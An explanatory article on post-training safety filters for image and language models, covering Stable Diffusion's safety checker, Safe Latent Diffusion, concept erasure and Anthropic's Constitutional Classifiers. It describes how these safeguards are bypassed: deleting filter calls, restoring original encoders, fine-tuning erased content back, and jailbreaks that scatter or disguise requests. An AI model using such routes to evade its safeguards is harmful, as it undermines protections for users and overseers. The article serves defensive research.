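# Adding content filters to AI models after training, and how far such changes go

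## What a trained model is and where a filter can be added

Generative AI models produce images or text in response to a written request, called a prompt. Developers train them on huge collections of material from the internet, and the models pick up whatever those collections contain, including pornography, gore and dangerous technical instructions. A developer can clean the collection before training, but often the model already exists and the developer has to add a filter to it. The recurring question is whether such a filter removes an ability or only hides it.

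Much of the research uses Stable Diffusion, an image generator that the CompVis group at LMU Munich and the companies Runway and Stability AI released in August 2022 for anyone to download. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* warns that the training data contains adult material and that the model needs additional safety mechanisms before anyone uses it in a product.

### Weights, pretraining and fine-tuning

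A model of this kind is a long chain of multiplications and additions. Its weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how it turns input into output. The first Stable Diffusion has roughly a billion weights; GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion. Training starts with arbitrary weights. A program runs the model on an example, measures the error, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and moves on to the next example.

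Pretraining is the first and largest run of this procedure, on a broad corpus of text or images. Fine-tuning continues the same procedure from the pretrained weights with a smaller set of examples. It can change a model in either direction, so after one person fine-tunes a model to stop producing nudity, another can fine-tune it to produce nudity again.

Fine-tuning all the weights of a large model yields a second model just as large. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced a cheaper way, low-rank adaptation. It freezes each original table of weights, W₀, and trains only a small addition to it:

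W = W₀ + BA

B is a tall, narrow table and A a short, wide one. In GPT-3, a typical W₀ has 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns, or about 151 million numbers. If B has only four columns and A only four rows, the two together hold about 98,000 numbers. On GPT-3, storing only A and B cut the file for a fine-tuned version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. B starts at zero, so the model behaves as it did before until training changes B. Because BA is simply added to W₀, anyone who has the adapter can also subtract BA to get W₀ back. A safety change that ships as a separate adapter is therefore as easy to remove as to add.

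### Why nobody can cut out "the nudity part"

Developers can't simply look up the weights that store nudity and set them to zero, because weights carry no labels and neurons, the units whose values a model computes from its weights, rarely stand for one thing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, describes widespread evidence that single neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. A common explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons, so the features have to share neurons. The review cautions that mixed neurons do not prove superposition, but the practical problem is the same whatever the cause. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) points out that switching off a neuron that helps depict nudity also disturbs any other concepts it encodes.

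Researchers can still narrow the search by interfering with one part of a running model and checking whether a given object or style disappears from the picture. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) used this technique on Stable Diffusion. It found visual attributes spread across the part of the model that draws the image, in a different pattern for each attribute, and a single decisive layer in the part that reads the prompt. *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024) reported that the technique failed on newer models such as Stable Diffusion XL, but that a different kind of intervention traced styles and objects to a small fraction of the layers. *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* (2025) said it was still unclear where safety-related content is located in later designs such as FLUX.

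Nudity is therefore represented unevenly across the model, and better tools may locate it more precisely. *Concept Acupuncturist* used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that splits the activity of mixed neurons into features closer to a single meaning, and found features for nakedness concentrated in particular blocks. But even a small fraction of the layers contains millions of weights that the model also uses to generate everything else.

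### From prompt to output

Stable Diffusion has three components: a text encoder, a denoiser and an image autoencoder. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) uses these components to sort the methods that alter the model. The text encoder, a pretrained network called CLIP, turns the prompt into a list of vectors, one for each word or piece of a word. The autoencoder converts images to a compressed form and back. It compresses a 512 by 512 pixel image with three colour values per pixel (786,432 numbers) into a 64 by 64 grid with four values per cell (16,384 numbers). Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) introduced this compression in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* because diffusion models that worked on full-size images took so much computation to train and run.

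The denoiser generates the image in compressed form. In training, a program adds random noise to a compressed image and has the denoiser predict that noise from the noisy image and its caption. The error is the squared difference between the predicted and actual noise. To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise, has the denoiser predict the noise, subtracts a little of the prediction, and repeats, typically a few dozen times. The autoencoder then expands the result into pixels.

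The prompt enters at each of these steps through cross-attention layers. In each layer, one weight table turns the half-finished image into queries, and two others turn the text vectors into keys and values. The layer compares queries with keys to set how much of each word's value to mix into each region of the image. Researchers often edit the two tables applied to the text, because these tables are small and all the prompt's influence on the denoiser passes through them. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, text and image instead attend to each other jointly, but *TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) notes that meaning still enters through the text encoder.

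A denoiser that merely receives the prompt tends to follow it loosely. The usual cure is classifier-free guidance, from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training the program now and then blanks out the caption (10% of the time in Stable Diffusion 1.4), so that one network learns to predict noise both with and without a prompt. During generation it makes both predictions at each step and exaggerates the difference between them:

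guided prediction = unprompted + s × (prompted − unprompted)

The number s is the guidance scale, which the sample code for Stable Diffusion sets to 7.5. If the unprompted prediction for one of the 16,384 values is 0.2 and the prompted one is 0.5, the guided prediction is 0.2 + 7.5 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 2.45. With s = 1 it would be 0.5, the same as the prompted prediction. The higher scale makes pictures match the prompt more closely but vary less. Ho and Salimans write the same rule as (1 + w) × prompted − w × unprompted, so s = 7.5 corresponds to w = 6.5. According to the textbook *Generative Models* (2026), DALL-E 2 and Google's Imagen also adopted guidance. Filter-builders can use the rule to push an image away from unwanted content by describing that content and reversing the sign.

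A language model takes in text and produces text. It splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. A program picks one, appends it and runs the model again. Pretraining adjusts the weights so that the tokens that follow in the training text get high probability, and fine-tuning does the same with chosen pairs of requests and answers. The model contains attention layers, which mix information between positions in the text, and simpler layers that process each position by itself. Everything said above about adapters and mixed neurons also applies to a language model's weights, but the model has no denoiser or guidance scale.

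### Four places to intervene

A developer can put a filter around the model, act on the computation while the model runs, alter the weights, or change the training. Who can undo the change depends on how the developer offers the model. Users of an open-weight model have the weights on their own machines, while users of a hosted service send prompts to the operator's computers and get only the output.

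| Place | What the developer does | Who can undo it with open weights | Who can undo it on a hosted service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the model | Runs an external filter, a separate program that checks prompts or outputs | Any user, by deleting the call to the filter | The operator |
| While it runs | Changes the internal computation at each step (run-time steering) | Any user, by running the model with ordinary code | The operator |
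| In its weights | Retrains or recalculates weights (concept erasure in image models, unlearning or refusal training in language models) | Any user with the data and hardware for fine-tuning, or with an unedited copy | The operator, and customers if the service lets them fine-tune |
| In its training | Removes material before pretraining (data filtering) or changes the training run | A user who can teach the model the missing material | The operator, and customers if the service lets them fine-tune |

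Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 13 erasure methods in *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. They judged methods that leave the weights unchanged potentially unsuitable for open release, because simple code changes can bypass them. The safety checker that came with Stable Diffusion also leaves the weights unchanged and can be bypassed in this way. Some changes to the weights are not much harder to reverse. Farashah and colleagues retrain only the text encoder, which takes seconds, but a user of Stable Diffusion 1.4 can replace the retrained encoder with the original CLIP encoder, which is public. If a model is already public, users can also download the unedited weights instead of an edited version. Erasure therefore offers more protection when a developer applies it before the first release.

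An ordinary user of a hosted service can take none of these routes and can only look for prompts that get past the filter. An external filter may then be as hard to remove as a change to the weights, so the operator can choose between them on cost and accuracy. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) reports that some developers of early image generators withheld their models, some offered them only behind guardrails, and some filtered the training data before publishing. Stable Diffusion's developers published their model and kept in the training data even the images that the dataset's makers had marked as potentially inappropriate.

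### How researchers measure a change

Three questions apply to any of these changes: does it work on ordinary prompts, does it last, and what else does it damage?

The standard test for ordinary prompts is I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts that Schramowski and colleagues took from real users of image generators. Chen and colleagues ran these prompts through a toxicity scorer, which rated only 1.5% as highly toxic. They then had three experts label one Stable Diffusion 1.4 image per prompt. The experts found nudity in 15.5% of the images, violence in 10.1% and horror in 20.7%. A list of forbidden words would therefore miss much of this content.

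Few researchers label thousands of images by hand, and for nudity they mostly use NudeNet, a detector that marks exposed body parts and gives each a confidence score. They then count the marks above some threshold. In *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026), unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 gave 646 detections on I2P at a threshold of 0.6, several recent methods gave 18 to 23, and the paper's own method gave 15. Each detection is a body part, and the list of parts can include feet, armpits and bellies, as it does in *SHIFT* (2026), so a single picture of a swimmer may add several. Counts from different papers are hardly comparable, because both the list of parts and the threshold can vary. *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (2024) uses a threshold of 0.45 for one model and 0.6 for another to match earlier papers, and *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure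 in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses 0.8 to reduce false alarms.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models*, tested the nudity detector NudeNet on real and generated images. About 99% of the images it flagged did show nudity, but it caught only 50 to 57% of the nude images. *VisualErase* (2026) reports the opposite problem. NudeNet flagged 36 of 118 images in which a stricter check found no recognisable nudity, reacting instead to blur, armour, male torsos and puppets. (The stricter check missed four of 19 real cases on another set of images.) The results probably differ because Liu and colleagues used fairly clean examples, while *VisualErase* used images from attacks on models after erasure, which are often distorted. A low NudeNet count is therefore weaker evidence of successful erasure than it looks, and a high count under attack can overstate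 the failure.

A change lasts if it survives attempts to undo it and continued use of the model. Testers search for prompts that bring the content back, and they fine-tune the altered model again to look for relearning, the return of a removed ability. The amount of further training needed for relearning is the model's tamper resistance. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) tests ESD, a method that retrains Stable Diffusion's weights. The NudeNet detector found nudity in 44% of the test images after erasure, and in 50% after a round of DreamBooth, a popular way of teaching a model one subject. Under one prompt-searching attack, the rate rose from 76% to 91%.

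Researchers commonly use two scores to measure damage to everything else. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures image quality. A separate network extracts features from a batch of generated images and a batch of real ones, and the FID is the distance between the two feature distributions, so lower is better. The CLIP score measures how closely an image matches its prompt by comparing CLIP's vectors for the two, and higher means more similar. Some researchers also use the CLIP score to judge whether a concept has been removed, but Liu and colleagues found that it cannot establish this because the scores of images with and without the concept overlap heavily.

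A method that does well on one of the three questions tends to do worse on another. Farashah and colleagues explain that a change strong enough to suppress a concept everywhere tends to affect harmless prompts too, while one that spares every harmless prompt leaves gaps for an attacker. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, the method MACE removed 85% of unsafe images when the prompts came from an automated attack, but only 34% on ordinary test sets. It also had the worst FID of the 13 methods, 51.2 against 17.8 for the best, and the worst CLIP score. Another method, SalUn, suppressed feet, armpits and bellies more thoroughly than genitals, breasts and buttocks. Chen and colleagues attribute this to its training on unsafe images, through which the model learned to associate the whole human body with nudity.

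## The safety checker shipped with Stable Diffusion: a filter outside the model

Stability AI announced a release of Stable Diffusion to researchers on 10 August 2022 and opened the model to everyone twelve days later. *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (Rando, Paleka and colleagues, 2022) reports that the safety checker was added to the public code only three days before the full release. The checker is an external filter that runs after the model has finished a picture and either lets the picture through or replaces it with a black one. The developers did not document it, so Rando and colleagues worked out its design from the source code.

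### How the checker worked

Stable Diffusion already used CLIP's text encoder to turn prompts into vectors. CLIP also has an image encoder, which OpenAI trained together with the text encoder on pictures and their captions, so that a picture and a fitting caption get similar vectors. The vector for a nude image, for example, is close to the vector for "nudity". The checker's developers chose 17 words and phrases for unwanted content, ran them through the text encoder and stored the vectors.

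When the model finishes a picture, the checker does the following:

1. CLIP's image encoder turns the whole picture into one vector.
2. The checker computes the cosine similarity between that vector and each of the 17 stored vectors.
3. It compares each similarity with a threshold that the developers set for that concept.
4. If any similarity exceeds its threshold, the checker blacks out the picture.

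Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the vectors number by number and adds the products, and the bottom multiplies their lengths. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top is 12 + 12 = 24 and the bottom is 5 × 5 = 25, so the similarity is 0.96. Vectors that point in the same direction have a similarity of 1, and unrelated ones have a similarity of about 0. The same arithmetic applies to CLIP's vectors, which contain hundreds of numbers.

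The checker also has three "special care" vectors, which represent depictions of children. If a picture is close to one of these, the checker lowers the other 17 thresholds. For example, suppose this lowers the threshold for a sexual concept from 0.20 to 0.19. A picture that scores 0.195 for that concept then fails if CLIP places it near one of the three vectors, and passes otherwise.

### What it covered and what it missed

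The developers published the 17 vectors but not the words they were computed from, and told Rando and colleagues that this was to limit users' exposure to explicit content. CLIP is public and always gives the same word the same vector, so Rando and colleagues ran a long list of candidate words through it and looked for matches. They recovered 15 of the 17 words exactly and found near-perfect matches for the other two.

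All 17 concepts that the checker blocked referred to nudity or sex. It did not block violence or gore, and the violent pictures that Rando and colleagues generated passed through it. This is a large gap, since horror was more common than nudity in the I2P images that Chen and colleagues had experts label.

The checker also made mistakes with the content it did cover. Because one vector has to summarise a whole picture, explicit content in a small part of a busy scene may not push the similarity over the threshold. The checker also raised false alarms. When Rando and colleagues asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, it blocked 8 of 15 attempts. It blocked none when they substituted Joe Biden, Penelope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman". CLIP places pictures of Trump near the vector for "NSFW" (not safe for work). The test was small and informal, but it shows a weakness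 in the design, because the checker inherits whatever associations CLIP learned in training, and nobody can see them by reading the list of banned words.

*UnsafeBench* (2024), a comparison of image safety classifiers, describes several other filters that use CLIP's image encoder but learn from labelled pictures. Q16's developers started with two phrases, roughly "this image is positive" and "this image is negative", and adjusted the phrases' vectors until they best separated a labelled set of images. Another filter was trained on 800 labelled pictures from image generators. Labelled examples let a developer cover violence as easily as nudity. The 2022 checker is still in use, though, for example as one of four automatic judges of generated images in *No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026).

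Rando and colleagues judged the checker unsuitable for applications with high safety standards and thought cleaning the training data would probably be much more effective. Anyone running the open code could leave the checker out, so its error rates matter mainly to companies that offer the model as a hosted service.

### Why most alarms can be false

A filter that classifies nearly every image correctly can still be wrong about most of the images it flags. Suppose a service generates a million images, of which 1,000 (0.1%) break its rules. If the filter catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it flags 950 images that break the rules and 9,990 that don't.

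- Correct flags: 95% of 1,000 = 950
- Wrong flags: 1% of 999,000 = 9,990
- Precision, the share of flags that are correct: 950 / (950 + 9,990) = about 9%

Fifty violating images also get through. Precision is low because harmless images outnumber violating ones by 999 to 1, so even a small error rate on them produces many mistakes. It improves if the filter raises fewer false alarms or if violating images are more common:

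| Violating images | False-alarm rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 950 | about 500 | 66% |
| 10% | 1% | 95,000 | 9,000 | 91% |

The top and bottom rows describe the same filter on different traffic. A developer who tests the filter on a collection where 10% of the images are violating will measure 91% precision, but a customer who runs it on ordinary traffic may get 9%.

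Whether 9% is acceptable depends on what happens to a flagged image. If the service only blanks it, users lose about one harmless picture in a hundred and can try again. If the service closes accounts or reports people to the police, 9,990 wrong flags would be intolerable without human reviewers, and somebody would have to pay them to go through nearly 11,000 images to find the 950 that were flagged correctly.

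### OpenAI's classifier for child abuse images

A filter for child sexual abuse material is the clearest case of one whose flags have serious consequences. Online services have long relied on hash matching, which compares an image with digital fingerprints of known abuse images. A new image has no fingerprint on file, and image generators can produce new images in any quantity. Services therefore add classifiers, which estimate how likely a new image is to show abuse.

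In November 2026 OpenAI (2026) released such a classifier with a model card, which describes how a model was built, how well it performs and where it fails. The classifier is free for approved organisations and gives a separate signal for images that may be AI-generated. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American non-profit that receives reports of such material, helped OpenAI train and evaluate it. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), no developer had published a model card for this kind of classifier before. ROOST, which makes free safety software and connected the classifier to its own review tool, says OpenAI approves only organisations that can review flagged images and report them to the center.

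OpenAI compared the classifier with its existing tool on images that users had uploaded. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports the company's estimate that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images and find roughly the same number of abusive ones. For every 100 images the old tool flagged, the new one would flag 52, so each flag would be nearly twice as likely to be correct, and reviewers would have about half as many images to check. The comparison does not measure how many abuse images both tools missed.

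Reviewers at fal, which hosts image generators and tried the classifier early, confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. SafetyKit, another early user, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations. These results are hard to compare because the first is the share of flags that reviewers confirmed, the second is the share of cases detected, and each company used its own material.

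In *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out a racial gap in the card's results. The main signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5 to 90.3% for the other racial groups. If the test images resemble real ones, abuse of Black children is more likely to go undetected. Rodriguez and colleagues credit OpenAI for publishing the gap and note that nobody can tell whether rival classifiers do better, because their makers publish no such figures.

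OpenAI also discloses that the classifier performs worse on images of the youngest children and that the company has not tested it on video. In the card, OpenAI explains why precision can differ greatly between a prepared test set and real traffic, which is the problem in the table above.

### Constitutional Classifiers: the same idea for text

The external filters Anthropic built for its language model Claude have a narrower purpose. They are meant to stop Claude from giving detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Claude is already trained to refuse such requests, but people keep finding jailbreaks, ways of phrasing a request that get around the refusal. The filters are also language models. Anthropic writes a "constitution", a list of rules about what is and isn't allowed, generates artificial conversations that follow or break the rules, and trains the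 filters to tell them apart.

The version in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) had two filters. One checked the user's prompt, and the other checked Claude's answer as it appeared and could cut it off. On 5,000 real conversations, the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. They also increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, describes a second version. Further testing had shown that checking prompts and answers separately misses some attacks. An attacker can scatter a request among harmless material so that the prompt looks safe, or have the model disguise its answer so that it looks safe when read without the prompt. The second version therefore uses an exchange classifier, which checks the answer together with the prompt.

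In tests with people paid to break the system, attackers found 13 serious weaknesses in the older design over 695,000 queries and two in the exchange classifier over 226,000. The rate is less than half as high, but the counts are small. At the old rate, 226,000 queries would have turned up about four weaknesses, so finding two could easily be luck. The more convincing argument for the exchange classifier is that it can compare the prompt with the response, which makes a disguise that depends on the prompt harder to keep up.

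The exchange classifier took about 50% more compute to run than the older pair. Cunningham and colleagues reduced the compute needed by checking in two stages. A filter that uses little compute screens everything, and a more accurate one checks only what the first flags. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because a flag there leads to a second check rather than a refusal. In one version, about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage.

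In the final system the cheap filter is a linear probe, which takes the values that Claude computes anyway while it writes, multiplies each by a learned number, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

probability of harm = σ(W · ψ + b)

Here ψ is the list of Claude's internal values at a given token, W and b are numbers learned from labelled conversations, and σ converts any sum to a number between 0 and 1. In training, Cunningham and colleagues average the sums over a window of neighbouring tokens so that one odd word cannot mark a whole conversation as harmful. The probe needs almost no extra computation because it uses internal values that Claude has already computed. The filter is therefore no longer entirely outside the model, though it does not change those values or the weights.

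| | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| What it checks | Prompt and answer separately | Answer together with prompt, plus Claude's internal values |
| Refusals on real traffic | 0.38 percentage points more | 0.05% of traffic flagged |
| Computing cost | 23.7% on top of the model's own | More than 40 times less than the exchange classifier |

The 40-fold saving in compute is relative to the exchange classifier, which used 50% more compute than the 2025 system. The saving relative to the 2025 system is therefore roughly 27-fold. The filter now flags one conversation in 2,000, and the false alarm rate is lower than that because some of those flags must be correct.

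In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, no attacker got answers to all eight of Anthropic's test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. This is strong evidence for those eight questions, which cover one class of weapons, but weaker evidence for anything broader. Expert attackers outside the paid programme did break an intermediate version, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

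An attack that gets past the filter may also make the model perform worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions, with and without two disguises of the kind that had worked against the older filters. It answered 74.2% correctly without a disguise, 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. The variation worries them because someone may find a disguise that barely reduces the model's accuracy.

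### Filters that read their rules

To make a conventional classifier cover something new, a developer has to collect examples and retrain it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight language model, avoids this by taking a written policy along with the content and producing a decision with its reasoning. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* explains that developers can change the policy whenever they like, because they supply it when the model runs rather than during training. A service could therefore add a rule against a new kind of abuse on the same day it discovers it.

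OpenAI acknowledges in its *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* that a model that reasons through a policy, though flexible, can be slow and expensive to run, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still be more accurate. A busy service may therefore want a trained classifier for the content it sees every day and a policy-reading model for new or unusual cases.

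OpenAI uses a similar model, trained to reason about content policies, to guard its image generator. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes checks on the request before it reaches the generator, on any text and images that go into the generator, and on the finished picture. When a weapons expert found that a few generated infographics might help a novice make dangerous substances, OpenAI wrote a biological-risk policy for images and had the same safety model apply it to all inputs and outputs. The 2022 checker, with its 17 fixed vectors, could not judge whether the instructions in a diagram were accurate.

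OpenAI tested the whole system with prompts designed to produce forbidden images, in both the ordinary instant mode and a thinking mode, in which a language model reasons about the request before generating a picture. It used an automatic grader to decide which images broke the rules.

| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating images | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
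| Caught by the image check | 87.3% of violating images | 76.9% |
| Caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by at least one | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed by both | 27 images | 58 images |

Using both checks helps, since in instant mode the prompt check caught 60 violating images that the image check had missed. The filters did worse in thinking mode, but the share of all generated images that were violating and undetected was almost the same in both modes (0.8% and 0.9%). OpenAI had trained the thinking model to turn forbidden requests into harmless ones, so far fewer violating images reached the filters, and those that did were probably harder to catch. The results don't include the number of harmless images the filters blocked.

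The filters cannot make the generator's pictures worse, and OpenAI can adjust or remove them at any time. But the generator can still make forbidden images, and in instant mode it did so for more than a fifth of the test prompts.

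## Safe Latent Diffusion: steering an image while it is being made

Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), which Schramowski and colleagues published in 2022, changes a picture while the model is still generating it, whereas an external filter can only block the picture. It was the first well-tested way to steer a finished image model away from unwanted content without retraining it. SLD needs no separate classifier because it uses what the model has already learned about that content. Its default description of unwanted content lists 20 items, including "hate", "nudity", "blood" and "theft", and anyone running the model can edit the list.

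### How the push works

To the two noise predictions of classifier-free guidance, SLD adds a third, based on the description of unwanted content, so the denoiser does about 50% more work. SLD then subtracts a safety term, γ:

guided prediction = unprompted + s × (prompted − unprompted − γ)

γ = μ × (unwanted − unprompted)

If γ is zero, this is ordinary guidance. The number μ sets the strength of the push, and SLD calculates it separately for each of the 16,384 values in the compressed image:

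- If (prompted − unwanted) is below a threshold λ, μ is the size of that difference multiplied by a safety scale, up to a maximum of 1.
- Otherwise μ is 0 and SLD leaves the value alone.

(The published formula has "max" where the accompanying text describes a cap, which would be "min".)

In the earlier example, the unprompted prediction was 0.2, the prompted one 0.5 and the guided one 2.45. If the unwanted text gives a prediction of 0.6, the threshold is 0.01 and the safety scale is 1,000, then the difference, 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, is below the threshold. Its size times the scale is 100, so μ is capped at 1 and γ is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. The guided prediction becomes 0.2 + 7.5 × (0.5 − 0.2 − 0.4) = −0.55. If the unwanted text gives 0.3 instead, the difference of 0.2 is above the threshold, so the guided prediction stays at 2.45.

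The threshold is meant to limit the push to places where the prompt is moving the image towards the unwanted content, but it does this only roughly. In the second case, the prompt and the unwanted text both raise the value, yet SLD does nothing. *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* (2024), which proposes a rival method, describes SLD's test as a simple comparison of noise predictions.

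Two further settings control the timing. During a warm-up period SLD calculates the push but doesn't apply it. The early steps fix the composition of a picture and the later ones fill in detail, so a longer warm-up preserves more of the original. Momentum adds a running average of earlier pushes, ν, to the current one:

γ = μ × (unwanted − unprompted) + m × ν

next ν = β × ν + (1 − β) × γ

Here m sets the weight of the average, and β sets how slowly the average changes. Momentum strengthens the push on values that SLD keeps pushing in the same direction. It builds up during the warm-up, so a picture that is already largely unacceptable when the warm-up ends gets a stronger correction.

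Schramowski and colleagues supply four presets:

| Preset | Warm-up steps | Safety scale | Threshold λ | Momentum m | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 15 | 200 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Medium | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Strong | 7 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Maximum | 0 | 5,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The weak preset usually removes splashes of blood but not severe injuries, and it may leave nudity in an oil painting. When a prompt would produce a nude, the medium preset tends to add something like a bikini, and the two stronger presets add progressively more clothing.

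### Comparison with a negative prompt

Users of image generators already had a simpler tool, the negative prompt, which is a description of what the picture should not contain. The program uses the prediction for that text in place of the unprompted one:

guided prediction = unwanted + s × (prompted − unwanted)

In the example above, this gives 0.6 + 7.5 × (0.5 − 0.6) = −0.15. A negative prompt has no threshold, so it acts on every value in the image, even when the prompt isn't leading to anything unwanted. *SafeCFG* (2024) points out that this lowers the quality of harmless pictures. *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts* (2024) found that applying a negative prompt too early can distort the structure of the image. It found that applying one in the middle of the process works better, which supports SLD's warm-up.

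SLD's maximum preset is close to a negative prompt. With a threshold of 1 and a scale of 5,000, μ is 1 for nearly every value. If we ignore momentum, the SLD formula then simplifies to unprompted + s × (prompted − unwanted), which differs from the negative-prompt formula only in its first term. Schramowski and colleagues found that the two often change pictures to a similar degree. SLD's weaker presets offer something new because they can leave most of a picture unchanged. SLD also leaves the negative prompt free for users, who rely on it for other purposes.

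### How Schramowski and colleagues built I2P

Schramowski and colleagues first tried toxic prompts from a test for language models, but Stable Diffusion often turned these into pictures of random letters. They then searched Lexica, a website that stores Stable Diffusion users' pictures and prompts, using 26 words and phrases in seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. They kept the prompts behind the top 250 pictures from each search, up to 6,500 in total, and had 4,703 left after removing duplicates.

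Lexica matches a search phrase to the pictures, not to the wording of the prompts, which probably explains why so few I2P prompts contain offensive language. It also means that I2P reflects the images Stable Diffusion generated from these prompts in 2022, so it may be a less demanding test for a model that generates different images from them.

### What the tests found

Schramowski and colleagues generated ten images per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4. They counted an image as inappropriate if NudeNet detected exposed genitals or if Q16, the general-purpose classifier, flagged it. They measured FID separately on 30,000 ordinary captions.

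| | All I2P prompts | Sexual | Violence | Shocking | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 39% | 35% | 43% | 52% | 14.43 |
| Negative prompt | 18% | 12% | 24% | 28% | – |
| SLD, weak | 29% | 23% | 36% | 41% | 15.81 |
| SLD, medium | 19% | 14% | 23% | 30% | 16.90 |
| SLD, strong | 13% | 9% | 17% | 20% | 18.28 |
| SLD, maximum | 9% | 6% | 14% | 13% | 18.76 |

SLD clearly beat the negative prompt only at the strong and maximum presets. The medium preset did about as well as the negative prompt, and the weak one did worse.

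The classifiers also raised false alarms, at a rate Schramowski and colleagues estimate to be roughly that of the bottom row. Most of the images flagged at the maximum preset may therefore have been harmless, and the true rate without steering was probably below 39%. But some prompts do much worse than the average, even with steering. If a user tries 25 I2P prompts without steering, the worst of them is expected to give 96% inappropriate images. The strong preset lowers that figure to 72% and the maximum preset to 60%, although false alarms inflate these numbers too.

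Image quality, as measured by FID, fell slightly as the presets got stronger. In a survey, about 63% of judgements rated the steered image as equal to or better than the original in quality. Schramowski and colleagues conclude that people slightly preferred the steered images, but the 63% figure alone doesn't establish this, because it includes ties and the other 37% of judgements favoured the original.

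A separate experiment used harmless-sounding prompts of the form "Japanese body" or "Nigerian body" for 50 countries. Without steering, more than 75% of the images for Japan showed explicit nudity, compared with an average of 35% across all 50 countries. The strong preset cut these figures to 12% for Japan and about 9% on average. Countries with more nudity before steering still tended to have more afterwards, so SLD reduced a bias from the training data but did not remove it.

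*Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) tested SLD again on other prompts and got weaker results. On CoPro, a set covering seven kinds of unsafe content, SLD lowered the average rate of inappropriate images from 22.3% to 17.0%. On prompts that an attack program had designed to produce nudity, the rate fell only from 96.2% to 88.1%. The paper attributes this to SLD's use of one description of unwanted content both to detect a problem and to correct it, which works badly when harmful and harmless elements are mixed. The paper's add-on chooses at each step between a strong push, a gentler one and no extra push. With it, SLD's rates fell to 13.1% on CoPro and 16.9% on the attack prompts.

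The long list of unwanted things may be another weakness. *When Safety Collides* (2026) found that the directions leading away from different kinds of harm, such as sexual content and hate, persistently diverge, so they can interfere with each other when combined. It proposes steering away from only the category that best matches the developing image at each step.

### Steering with an outside judge

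SLD can only avoid what the model itself associates with words like "nudity". Carvajal Reyes, Fontbona and Tobar (2025), in *Towards SFW sampling for diffusion models via external conditioning*, used a separate model, CLIP, as the judge. At each step their method does the following:

1. It estimates the finished picture from the half-finished one.
2. CLIP measures how similar that estimate is to phrases such as "violence" and "nudity".
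3. If the similarity reaches 0.23, the method adjusts the estimate in the direction that lowers it. Otherwise the step goes ahead as normal.

Safe Latent Diffusion was tested on the I2P prompts tagged for sexual content, violence or harassment. The share of images with detected nudity fell from 15.9% to 5.3% in the best version. Erased Stable Diffusion, which retrains the weights, reached 4.0%. On ordinary captions, the average score from a model trained to predict how visually appealing people find a picture fell only from 5.08 to 5.00.

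The results depended heavily on the choice of phrases. One version used the concepts from Stable Diffusion's safety checker, all of which were sexual. It reduced nudity but raised the share of images that Q16 flagged as inappropriate from 30.8% to 35.9%. Carvajal Reyes and colleagues suggest that lower image quality may have made some images more disturbing.

### Replacing values inside the model

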